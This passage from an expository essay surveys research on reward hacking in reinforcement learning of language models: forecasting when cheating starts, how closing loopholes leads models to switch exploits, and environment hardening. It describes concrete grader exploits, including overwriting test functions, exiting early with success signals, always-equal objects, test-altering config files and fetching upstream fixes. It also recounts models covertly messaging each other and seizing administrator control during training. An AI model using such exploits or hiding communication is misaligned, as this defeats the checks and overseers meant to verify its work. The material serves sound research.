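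Even for a single exploit, whether the failure looks smooth or sudden also depends on the metric. In the two-behavior model, the exploit's share of rollouts looks flat for dozens of steps and then rises sharply, while its log-odds follow a straight line from the first step. If the exploit starts at a share of 0.0001, an engineer who counts exploits in batches of 256 rollouts would not see an average of one per batch until about step 37. To plot the log-odds before then, the engineer would have to know which exploit to look for.

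Pooling tasks can create a trend where no individual task has one. Say a model passes an easy problem half the time, and 2 percent of those passes are hacks. It passes a hard problem 2 percent of the time, and half of those passes are hacks. Over both problems, about 4 percent of passes are hacks. If training raises both pass rates to 100 percent without changing the share of hacks within either problem, the combined share rises to 26 percent. Li and colleagues calculated that pooling alone would raise the measured share by 5.7 percentage points in their environment. Two of their metrics also moved in opposite directions on the same runs. When all problems accepted the same wrong answer, its average share of accepted answers rose slightly, but its average log-odds against the correct answer fell, because it replaced the correct answer on a few problems and became much rarer on most.

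### When the losses become severe

How far an exploit spreads doesn't determine how much harm it does. Kwa and colleagues studied heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally huge. Even a strict limit on KL divergence gives no protection against such errors.

Suppose an error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Initially, one in a billion outputs is overrated by more than 1,000 points. Raising that share to one in a thousand adds at least about 1 point to the average proxy reward and requires a KL divergence of roughly 0.013 nats from the original policy. Outputs overrated by a million points can provide the same gain with about 0.00003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 1 point would require half a nat. With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while behaving almost exactly as before, so its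 true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the only failure is that optimization brings no real benefit.

Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. The two open reward models they examined mostly gave scores that looked light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. A bounded reward rules the problem out. A pass/fail grader gives a score of at most 1, so an exploit in one rollout in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the average. Test tampering does its damage by becoming common, and the policy's KL divergence must increase for that to happen.

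Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that makes errors only on outputs of middling quality, though its errors average zero at every level of quality. Only those middling outputs can score above their true quality, so strong selection chooses them over excellent ones.

None of this concerns damage outside the training run. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked when a capable agent with a flawed objective would be much worse than a useless one. Their agent knows how its environment works, cares only about outcomes, and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. They point out that an untrained robot would probably fall over and do little good or harm, while a superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit it. They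 set a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and count anything below it as catastrophic.

Malice is the wrong standard of comparison for a policy that maximizes $R$, because only an attacker that maximizes $R - R^*$ is rewarded for lowering $R^*$. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that an agent with the wrong goal causes harm as a side effect, as people do to animals when they cut down a rainforest, and that deliberate cruelty would be much worse. The paper therefore measures how far an agent undoes the benefits of past human activity.

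In the earlier paper, they prove that an agent can stay above the threshold only if the proxy contains enough information about the true reward, measured in bits:

$$I(R^*; R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v_{\text{safe}} \,\|\, v_{\text{random}})$$

Here $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the threshold and $v_{\text{random}}$ is slightly above the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. The divergence compares two coins that land heads with those probabilities. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and $q$ is the largest of these chances. If $q$ is one in a million, the proxy has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes for at least one to be attainable.

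The agent is dangerous because it is competent. If it made random changes to the software that runs an energy grid, few would be accepted. A highly capable agent rewarded for having few outages could loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator that tests its code. The designers could rule out this failure once they thought of it, but they could not rule out every similar failure.

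The formula gives a large number only if its inputs are extreme. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for the random goal and $q$ at one in a million, it gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is a small dataset. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

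They also prove that limited pressure can be useful, using a version of the reweighting formula that applies to whole plans. For any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive level of pressure will do better than the best uninformed plan, provided that some uninformed plans are better than others. The theorem doesn't specify that level.

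The proof of danger depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, although an extension lets groups of similar outcomes share a value. It also assumes that the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and can't correct it later. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent fully maximizes the proxy. A language model that developers train for a limited time and then freeze may not pursue any outcome so consistently, and Marklund and colleagues leave the safety of such models to future work.

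## Whether the start of cheating can be predicted

If cheating spreads along a simple curve, an engineer who knows where the curve starts and how fast it rises can predict when cheating will take over. Real runs are more complicated than a model with two behaviors, because a policy trains on hundreds of problems in some order, solves some of them honestly, and may carry an exploit from one problem to another. Researchers have still predicted the onset of cheating to within about 11 percent on average, but they needed much more information than the starting rate.

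### Forecasting onset from smaller runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) aimed to predict the start of cheating before a training run begins. They collected 325 runs covering 33 *recipes*. A recipe specifies the starting model, the training problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. The runs produced over 19.3 million rollouts and used about 9,000 GPU-hours.

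Nearly all the runs used LeetCode problems with the `run_tests()` fault. An answer counted as a hack if it contained a fake version of that function, even if its solution was correct. In another 20 runs, the prompt showed a few example tests and the grader accepted any program that passed them, so a model could hard-code the expected outputs. The researchers defined onset as the point at which half of all rollouts were hacks.

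SimHack, the simulator, stores three probabilities for each problem: that the policy answers correctly, that it hacks, and that it does anything else, such as writing code that fails. It does not run a language model. To set the starting probabilities for the `run_tests()` problems, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers per problem from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning.

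At each simulated step, SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws imaginary rollouts from their probabilities. It then compares each rollout's reward $q$ with the others for the same problem:

$$a = \frac{q - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If one of 16 rollouts is a successful hack and the rest fail, the hack gets $a = 3.9$. If eight honest rollouts also succeed, it gets only 0.9. Training therefore reinforces an exploit much more strongly on a hard problem than on one the model can often solve.

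SimHack uses these signals to update two numbers for every problem, the log of the ratio of correct answers to other answers and the log of the ratio of hacks to other answers. If $\Delta_t$ is how far training has moved one of these numbers by step $t$, the update is roughly

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta A)\,\Delta_t + \eta\, b$$

where $\eta$ follows the learning rate, and $A$ and $b$ depend on what the sampled rollouts did. The term $b$ adds a new shift, for example when a hack that paid off on one problem makes hacking likelier on others. $A$ strengthens or weakens the shifts that have already built up. For a problem that the policy answers correctly 30 percent of the time and hacks 1 percent of the time, adding 1 to the hacking number raises hacks to 2.7 percent and lowers correct answers to 29.5 percent.

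Deng and colleagues fitted these rules to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all with the same recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for the larger Qwen3-4B, 100 times each, and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe. SimHack used information about the larger model's starting behavior but none about its training. Its predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean it put the recipes in the right order.

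For comparison, the researchers used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of the other five. The average error was 23.5 percent and the rank correlation was 0.67. Five real runs can predict onset less accurately than 100 simulated ones because onset varies by chance, and averaging over more runs removes more of that variation. However, SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting when the earliest fifth of runs would reach onset, which an engineer needs to know to choose a safe stopping point.

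One recipe makes both methods look more accurate than they are. It used less than half the usual learning rate, and both methods have an error of exactly zero on it. This is probably because no run reached onset, and the researchers assign the last step as the onset for any run that doesn't. Without that recipe, the average errors would be 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

The forecasts were useful for delaying cheating. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to pick four promising orders for the training problems, then trained real models with them. Cheating began on average 96.6 percent later than with four ordinary orders, and the models wrote slightly more correct solutions before it began. The ten small runs used to build the simulator took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model.

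Engineers could predict a sudden failure in this environment, contrary to what the adversarial framing implies for the second test. SimHack learned from smaller runs in which cheating had already spread, rather than extending a curve from the early part of a run, as Gao and colleagues did with reward models. The first few dozen steps in a new environment, before cheating spread, would have given it little to learn from.

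### How much the starting rate matters

Deng and colleagues found that a policy's initial rate of hacking did not determine when onset came. A policy that hacked more before training could take much longer to reach onset than one that had barely hacked. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times under different training recipes. More rollouts per problem could make onset come earlier, as one would expect if a rare exploit has to appear before training can reinforce it.

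In the runs with visible example tests, early programs that passed only the examples were most often simply wrong, and few were clear cases of hard-coding. Yet hard-coding eventually dominated. In one example of hard-coding, a rollout for a problem about counting the ways to color a grid returned the right number for three specific grid sizes and zero for every other size.

Earlier experiments suggested a closer link. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Jessica Li asked Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded those that contained a particular word. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps.

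| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Rarer words took longer to reach half of all stories, and the pattern is regular for words with starting rates above about 1 percent. "Forgotten" and "midnight" both fit the constant-rate model from the previous section, with log-odds rising by about 0.23 per step. At that rate, the three rarest words would have reached half of all stories in 23 to 28 steps. They took at least 44, and "Tuesday" was still in only 47.7 percent of stories when its run ended. The starting rates of these three words are also hard to measure, since they correspond to one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. Even their order may be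 partly luck.

Prime Intellect concludes that any exploit, however rare, can take over if training runs long enough. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because even "Tuesday" was common enough to appear about 20 times in a run without training increasing its frequency.

On the first test, the results fit neither framing, as in the constant-rate model. "Tuesday" started out about 50 times rarer than "forgotten" but still reached nearly half of the stories. Its low starting rate delayed the harm but didn't reduce it proportionally.

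### Competition from honest work

The starting rate is an incomplete guide partly because an exploit competes with honest solutions. Prime Intellect tested this by asking a model for short texts that met up to nine checkable requirements, such as using no commas, and secretly giving a bonus for the word "silver". When the model earned credit for each of seven requirements it met, and so could improve gradually, "silver" took 77 training steps to appear in half of the texts. When it had to meet all nine to earn any honest reward, which it almost never did, the word took 38 steps. Making the task too easy also shortened the time from 77 steps. With a single requirement that the model always met, "silver" took 47, because only the bonus could still raise the reward.

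In one case, an extra rule meant to be incompatible with the exploit made matters worse. Prime Intellect told the model to avoid words containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver". But many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule also limited how much reward the model could earn honestly, and the model learned to pursue the bonus instead.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They allowed the models to rewrite `run_tests()` but didn't prompt them to do so. Both models tried to rewrite it from the first step. Most attempts failed because the replacement functions still contained real checks that the models' own solutions could not pass.

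After about ten steps, the models mostly stopped tampering and tried to solve the problems, but they seldom succeeded. From about step 25 they returned to tampering, this time by replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and this soon became the dominant behavior in training. The same sequence appeared with five random seeds for each model.

An engineer who looked at these runs at step 20 would have seen cheating die out and might have expected the decline to continue. The frequency of early attempts was also a poor measure of the starting rate that matters, because the models often tried to tamper but rarely in a way that earned reward.

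Wu and Tang tested whether scarce honest reward caused the models to return to tampering by limiting how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to tampering sooner. In another experiment, which used easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to tampering. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of these problems and still returned to tampering.

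This is good evidence for one part of the average-case framing, because the loophole was always available and whether the model used it depended on its ordinary competence, whereas an attacker would have used it regardless. It also helps to explain why cheating in SimHack started earlier when easy problems came first, a common way to order training data, than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems to the end, when correct solutions are too rare to compete much with an exploit the model has already learned.

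### Where the exploit comes from

Some models never find an available exploit, and what they learned before reinforcement learning seems to matter a lot. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, but they could cheat by editing the problem file or the test file. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the actual task.

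Khalifa and colleagues then trained those six models to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests. This filter is common, but it can't remove cheats, because cheats pass too. About 1.2 percent of the solutions, fewer than 200, cheated. After this training, the models still almost never cheated. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, most learned to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80 to 90 percent of rollouts at their peak. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models remained below 20 percent.

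Khalifa and colleagues also raised the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000 from 5 to 10 and then 20 percent. Cheating generally began earlier at the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated in about 80 percent of rollouts at every share, as the takeover arithmetic predicts. Qwen2.5-3B, however, leveled off at about 19 percent with the lowest share and at 45 to 52 percent with the higher ones. For this model, the starting disposition affected how much it cheated as well as when it began, as the average-case framing predicts.

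The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always disabled the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the models that learned to cheat without examples, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. A forecast based on how often a model disables tests would have missed this second kind of cheating.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce cheating that mostly failed. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and added hints that could in principle let a model work out each exploit. It then tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheating was just buggy code that passed weak tests.

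EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. It fine-tuned models on half of the exploit types and tested them on the rest. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were similarly able to find exploits, and each found about 35 percent of them when told to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5 percent.

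That can't be the whole explanation, because smaller Qwen 3 models started using the `run_tests()` exploit in Deng and colleagues' runs. The tasks also differed. Each of EleutherAI's graders was open to only one type of exploit, and Li and colleagues' experiment with multiplication problems suggests that such narrow exploits spread less easily than a universal one like overwriting `run_tests()`.

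Whether a model starts cheating can depend on whether it knows an exploit. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, told four open models about three ways to fool a testing program, either in the prompt or through documents during earlier training. Reinforcement learning then amplified cheating in all four models. When the models learned the tricks from documents, they settled on different ones. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test process early with a success signal, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a file that made failed tests appear as passes.

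Null results like EleutherAI's help balance a published record that favors cases where cheating took over. But a model's resistance to cheating is fragile if fewer than 200 bad examples among 15,599 can remove it, and developers often train models on other models' outputs, which could contain such examples.

### Whether good character protects a model

If cheating depends on a model's initial inclinations, developers might hope to prevent it by teaching the model not to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested this by training gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. One version simply assigned the rules to the model, and another justified them by appeal to American interests. The training combined documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which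 a judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

The models then went through 50 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks with loopholes, and were evaluated on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so only a cheating program could pass. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The model with assigned rules reached 52 percent and the one with justified rules 13 percent. The gap between those two was no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it is not good evidence that giving reasons helped. After similar training on tasks without deliberate loopholes, the same two models cheated only 0.5 and 6.4 percent of the time.

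Khursheed and colleagues devoted about a quarter of the training to questions graded against the constitution, to remind the models of it, but this did not reduce cheating on programming tasks either. On tasks unlike the training, such as writing a thank-you note scored by how often it used phrases like "grateful", the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

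In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests and the models trained on a constitution to 60 percent, but after 120 steps the rates were about the same. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned the behavior about as slowly as the other constitution-trained models, so the delay didn't come from that rule. By the end, 92 percent of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent of the original model's.

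Good character could therefore delay the rewarded behavior but did not stop it, much like a low starting probability in the takeover model. The test was harsh because every programming environment had a loophole. It also involved only one language model, and a larger one might follow its rules more reliably.

Instructions have similarly mixed effects. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. Prime Intellect told its model not to write about metals while secretly rewarding the word "silver", and use of the word rose sharply at step 41 instead of step 64, perhaps because mentioning metals made the model more likely to produce it.

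### Forecasts of exploits nobody has seen

On balance, the dependence on starting behavior and honest reward favors the average-case framing, because both are ordinary properties of a model and its tasks that engineers can measure and sometimes change. Cheating can still take over a run even when its start is predictable. An engineer who expects it to start at step 100 can stop training at step 80, but would lose whatever honest improvement the remaining steps would have brought. If the run continues, even an accurate forecast won't reduce the damage.

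SimHack also depends on someone having already found the loophole. Deng and colleagues knew how models could cheat, had written rules to detect each hack, and could learn from complete runs on the same set of problems. They fitted separate simulators to the two loopholes and did not try to predict one from the other. If their rules had missed an exploit, it would have been counted as a correct answer or as "other", and the forecast would have left it out.

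Detectors are less reliable outside such controlled tasks. In Khursheed and colleagues' study, an AI monitor that could not see the models' reasoning caught 86 percent of the original gpt-oss-20b's hacks on one set of tasks, but only 61 percent of hacks by the models with a constitution. If a detector catches 61 percent of hacks, the true rate of cheating must be about 82 percent of rollouts before the measured rate reaches half.

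EleutherAI has tried to estimate the probability of an exploit while exploits are still too rare to count. It trained a copy of a model to produce exploits, took the opening words of the copy's reasoning, and had the original model continue from there. Suppose the original would write a given opening once in a million attempts, and a tenth of its continuations from that opening contain an exploit. That opening contributes one in ten million to the total probability, and adding up the contributions of many openings gives an estimate.

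Early in training, these estimates were too low by a factor of between a hundred and a hundred thousand. Most early exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so the sampled openings missed the most common routes to an exploit. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level, and correctly separated the exploit types that later became common from those that didn't. The task was easy, though, because it mostly required distinguishing models trained on exploits from models trained on other material. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning, where learning is much more regular than in reinforcement learning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a score that forecasts later cheating during reinforcement learning itself, even while the model still looks honest.

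## What happens when a loophole is closed

The third test is whether a model starts exploiting another flaw when engineers close one. The adversarial framing predicts that it will, because an attacker who is blocked may look for another way in. With random faults, repairing one gives no reason to expect another to appear. A model can make this shift even if nothing in the system notices the repair.

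### How selection can look like a response

Suppose a policy overwrites the tests in 90 percent of its rollouts, ends the test program early in 1 percent, and makes honest attempts that fail in the other 9 percent. Both exploits earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.91, and ending the program early earns only 0.09 more than average. If an engineer then protects the tests so that overwriting them no longer earns a reward, the average falls to 0.01. Ending the program early still earns 1, but that is now 0.99 above average, so training reinforces it eleven times as strongly as before.

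The same arithmetic can favor honest work. If the honest attempts succeeded 80 percent of the time, they too would score far above the new average, and they start out nine times as common as the surviving exploit. At the rate used in the two-behavior model, the exploit would need about 110 steps to become as common as the honest attempts. Which behavior grows after a repair depends on what else the policy already does and how much reward those behaviors earn.

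### Refreshing a reward model

With a learned reward model, the nearest thing to closing a loophole is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate how much this helps. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so $k$ rounds of length $d/k$ cover a total distance $d$. Each round then gains $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$, and all $k$ rounds together gain

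$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The first term is the gain from a single round, and the second is the extra gain from the refreshes. With the earlier made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, a single round peaks at $d \approx 4.5$ with a gain of 1.8 standard deviations. Covering the same distance in two rounds adds 1.2 to that gain, and covering it in four adds 2.5.

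Refreshing doesn't reduce the loss contained in $a$. Gao and colleagues attribute that loss to the regressional effect, in which selection favors noise that raises the proxy score as well as quality. If the proxy score rises by 1.5 for every unit of $d$ and $a$ is 1, the gap of 0.5 per unit remains after any number of rounds. At $d = 4.5$, that gap is about 2.2 standard deviations. New comparisons also can't correct mistakes that the people making them share, such as preferring an answer that only looks right.

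The formula can't hold for every $k$, since it predicts unlimited gains from ever more frequent refreshes. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down below some minimum distance per round, and left measuring that distance to later work.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. This loosely fits a total gain proportional to $\log k$ after $k$ rounds, under which the fourth round adds less than half as much as the second.

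Their most successful method, unlike the one in the derivation, restarted the policy from its original state each round and trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. A better reward model does not necessarily repair a policy that has already learned from a worse one. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

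In this smooth case, repairs mostly work as expected under the average-case framing. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrinks from round to round, and no new flaw of similar size replaces the old ones.

### Blocking exploits one at a time

Beigi and colleagues closed loopholes partway through a training run, so their experiment is an unusually direct test of whether a model moves to another flaw. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 3,200 competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed from an incomplete set, and the true score came from the full set. The grader had three loopholes: a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test process early, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The prompt contained only the problem.

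The proxy pass rate rose to 86 percent. The true pass rate peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent, while outright cheating rose to about 65 percent of rollouts. Plotted as averages, the two pass rates look much like Gao and colleagues' curves, but three specific exploits caused most of the decline in the true pass rate. Partial credit probably helped smooth the curves, because programs that passed the flawed grader and only some of the full tests became more common before outright cheating became dominant.

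To find out what the model had learned before it cheated openly, Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of programs at each checkpoint. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited grader would accept it, and how a wrong program might pass. Two other language models rated the answers. The model's ability to judge correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the grader at step 47, and its ability to explain an exploit at step 103. Cheating did not reach a sustained 25 percent of rollouts until step 164. The researchers call the three abilities together PRIME, short for "proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation".

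The PRIME score is the share of known cheating programs for which the model clearly shows all three abilities. It predicted later cheating better than the current cheating rate did. After 20 more steps, checkpoints that had high scores but had cheated in under 5 percent of rollouts were cheating in 37 percent, compared with 25 percent for checkpoints that had low scores but had already cheated in 15 to 30 percent.

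The model also changed how it described its exploits, defending 82 percent of the cheating programs as correct solutions at step 40 but only 14 percent by step 200. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the internal activity patterns associated with the three abilities, cheating fell by 26 percentage points, and the model's accuracy on coding tasks without a grader barely changed. This suggests that the abilities contribute to the cheating. But failed attempts also became more common, so they do not present suppression as a clean remedy.

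Larger models cheated more in this setting. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up cheating in 8 percent of rollouts, the 7-billion-parameter model in 48 percent, and the 14-billion-parameter model in 65 percent. These results support the adversarial prediction about stronger models more than the policy-size results for reward models did.

At about step 180, when the 14-billion-parameter model was cheating in 40 percent of rollouts, the researchers copied it and continued training the copies under different rewards. For three of the copies, they closed two loopholes and left one open.

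| Loophole left open | Rollouts using it 60 steps later |
|---|---|
| Object equal to anything | 61% |
| Configuration file | 54% |
| Early exit | 49% |

With two of the three loopholes closed, cheating still ended up fairly close to the 65 percent it reached with all three open, and the remaining exploit made up 85 to 91 percent of all cheating in each copy. Under the average-case framing, closing two loopholes should have removed their share of the harm. The model got better at explaining the remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using that exploit more.

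Another copy trained on the full tests, which none of the exploits could pass. Its cheating fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, and honest solutions recovered, but its PRIME score stayed at about 73 percent. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the flawed grader, and cheating returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, whereas reaching that level had taken 164 steps the first time.

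Much of the rebound follows from the cheating rate at which it started, although it looks like an attacker waiting for a chance. Rising from 3 to 25 percent adds 2.4 to the log-odds of cheating, whereas rising to 25 percent from one rollout in 10,000 would add 8.1. A correct reward had made the exploit rare, but not as rare as it was before training. A model that has learned to cheat and then stopped is therefore riskier than its current behavior suggests if a similar flaw reappears.

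### Whether hardened environments end cheating

Developers now rely heavily on *hardening*, which means removing loopholes from the environment. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* quotes Sara Price of Anthropic calling it the company's main defense against reward hacks. Hardening differs from penalizing the signs of cheating that a monitor sees, which can leave some of the cheating in place, as Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for MIRI.

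Many of the published cases involve leaked answers. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that task builders usually copy a software project's whole repository and reset it to just before some bug was fixed. If they do this carelessly, the fix remains in the stored history, and an agent can look it up instead of repairing the bug. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in early training runs also copied working code from build files and duplicate folders. The developers then removed those too.

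Sometimes a single fix appears to be enough. The Chinese company Xiaomi closed the leak of later code changes, checked repeatedly, and found no reward hacking by its model, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen team removed the usual leaks before training, but "many new ways of reward hacking" emerged in the later stages. The agents tried to reconnect their local copy of a project to the online original, or to download the original by other means. The team couldn't cut off the network, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a download tool. A manual inspection afterwards showed that the cheating had effectively stopped.

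In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team concluded from such episodes that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy becomes more capable. This is close to the adversarial framing, but the team's results show that closing loopholes can work. After the team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor of the agents' actions, the share of benchmark tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

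The team also found that agents in hardened environments still searched a project's history in 21 percent of rollouts, but those rollouts passed slightly less often than average. Agents retrieved a ready-made solution in about 4 percent of rollouts, and those passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall. These are only correlations, since agents may search more when a task is hard. Still, selection would probably favor retrieving solutions if nobody intervened.

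Xiaomi's later report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), gives the fullest account of trying to find loopholes before a policy does. The developers built a "hack agent" and gave it examples of earlier exploits. It found many loopholes that they had not seen in training and that their cleanup had missed. They closed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more, and repeated this until the agent could not exploit any environment. In the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of rollouts.

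That figure can't be attributed to hardening alone, because Xiaomi also trained the model on corrected examples of its own cheating, told it not to look up solutions, and gave confirmed cheating a reward of zero. The figure also leaves out any cheating that the audits missed. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that closing old exploits always leads to just as much cheating through new ones.

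Tests of finished models also show that hardening helps. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent and left the task success rate almost unchanged, at about 83 percent. The models had no further training in the hardened environments, so the result doesn't show whether they would have learned to get around the changes.

Many loopholes remain in other environments. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* used language models to write incorrect solutions that would pass the tests, with one attempt per task. The models succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1, all collections of tasks for coding agents. A separate review of 1,344 DeepSWE results on a public leaderboard found 12 incorrect solutions that had passed. Ordinary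 attempts therefore appear to exploit loopholes less often than deliberate attacks do.

### Retargeting and discovery

A policy can move to another flaw in two ways. In *retargeting*, it shifts to an exploit it has already learned or sometimes uses. In *discovery*, it finds one it had not been using at all. Retargeting requires only selection among existing behaviors, and an engineer can stop it by fixing a known list of flaws. If policies also discover new exploits, that list will never be complete.

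Beigi and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence of retargeting. All three exploits were known in advance, and the model was already cheating when the researchers closed two of them. The copy in which they closed all three could have tested for discovery, but the final PRIME score of 73 percent shows only that the model still understood the old exploits.

The Qwen agents' new routes to the online repository come closer to discovery, because the developers had not anticipated them and the routes appeared as the model became more capable. But every route led to the same published answer, so the agents had found new ways to take a familiar shortcut. Nobody measured how often the starting policy would have tried these routes. Xiaomi's hack agent discovered more varied exploits, but unlike a policy in training, it was built to look for them.

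In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeated the cycle of exploit and repair many times. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with later amendments removed. One model proposed plans, and a second simulated the results. Each successful exploit led to a new rule in the prompt, and plans that broke a rule received no reward. On the real regulations, the trained model found loopholes matching 61 percent of the amendments, compared with 43 percent for an untrained copy given the same growing list of rules.

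In five of these settings, training continued for 100 rounds, and new loopholes accumulated until the end. Later plans often kept the old mechanism and adapted it to the wording of the rules, which is closer to retargeting than to discovery. The model may also have read about the real loopholes before the experiment. In fictional settings, where memory would help less, sampling many plans from an untrained model found 61 percent of the planted loopholes, while training found 52 percent. In the main experiment, about 13 percent of the distinct exploits of real regulations and roughly a third of those in the invented settings matched no known amendment. Some of these may be real discoveries, but a language model did the matching, and a plan that looks clever in a simulation might fail in court.

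The most worrying case comes from the events that led up to the Hugging Face break-in. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models spent over two months exploiting an internal software system during training, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They seem to have discovered it through continued training, although two months of successful exploits had already given them a lot of practice.

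## When the trained model reasons about its grader

OpenAI's models found another way to communicate within days of losing the first. They may have been repeating whatever had earned reward before, or they may have worked out what would earn reward and looked for it. The fifth test depends on this difference. Both sides accept that a misaligned model could plan ways to get around its designers, and so would be an adversary even if the training process was not. They disagree about whether training tends to produce such models.

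### Habits and reward-seeking

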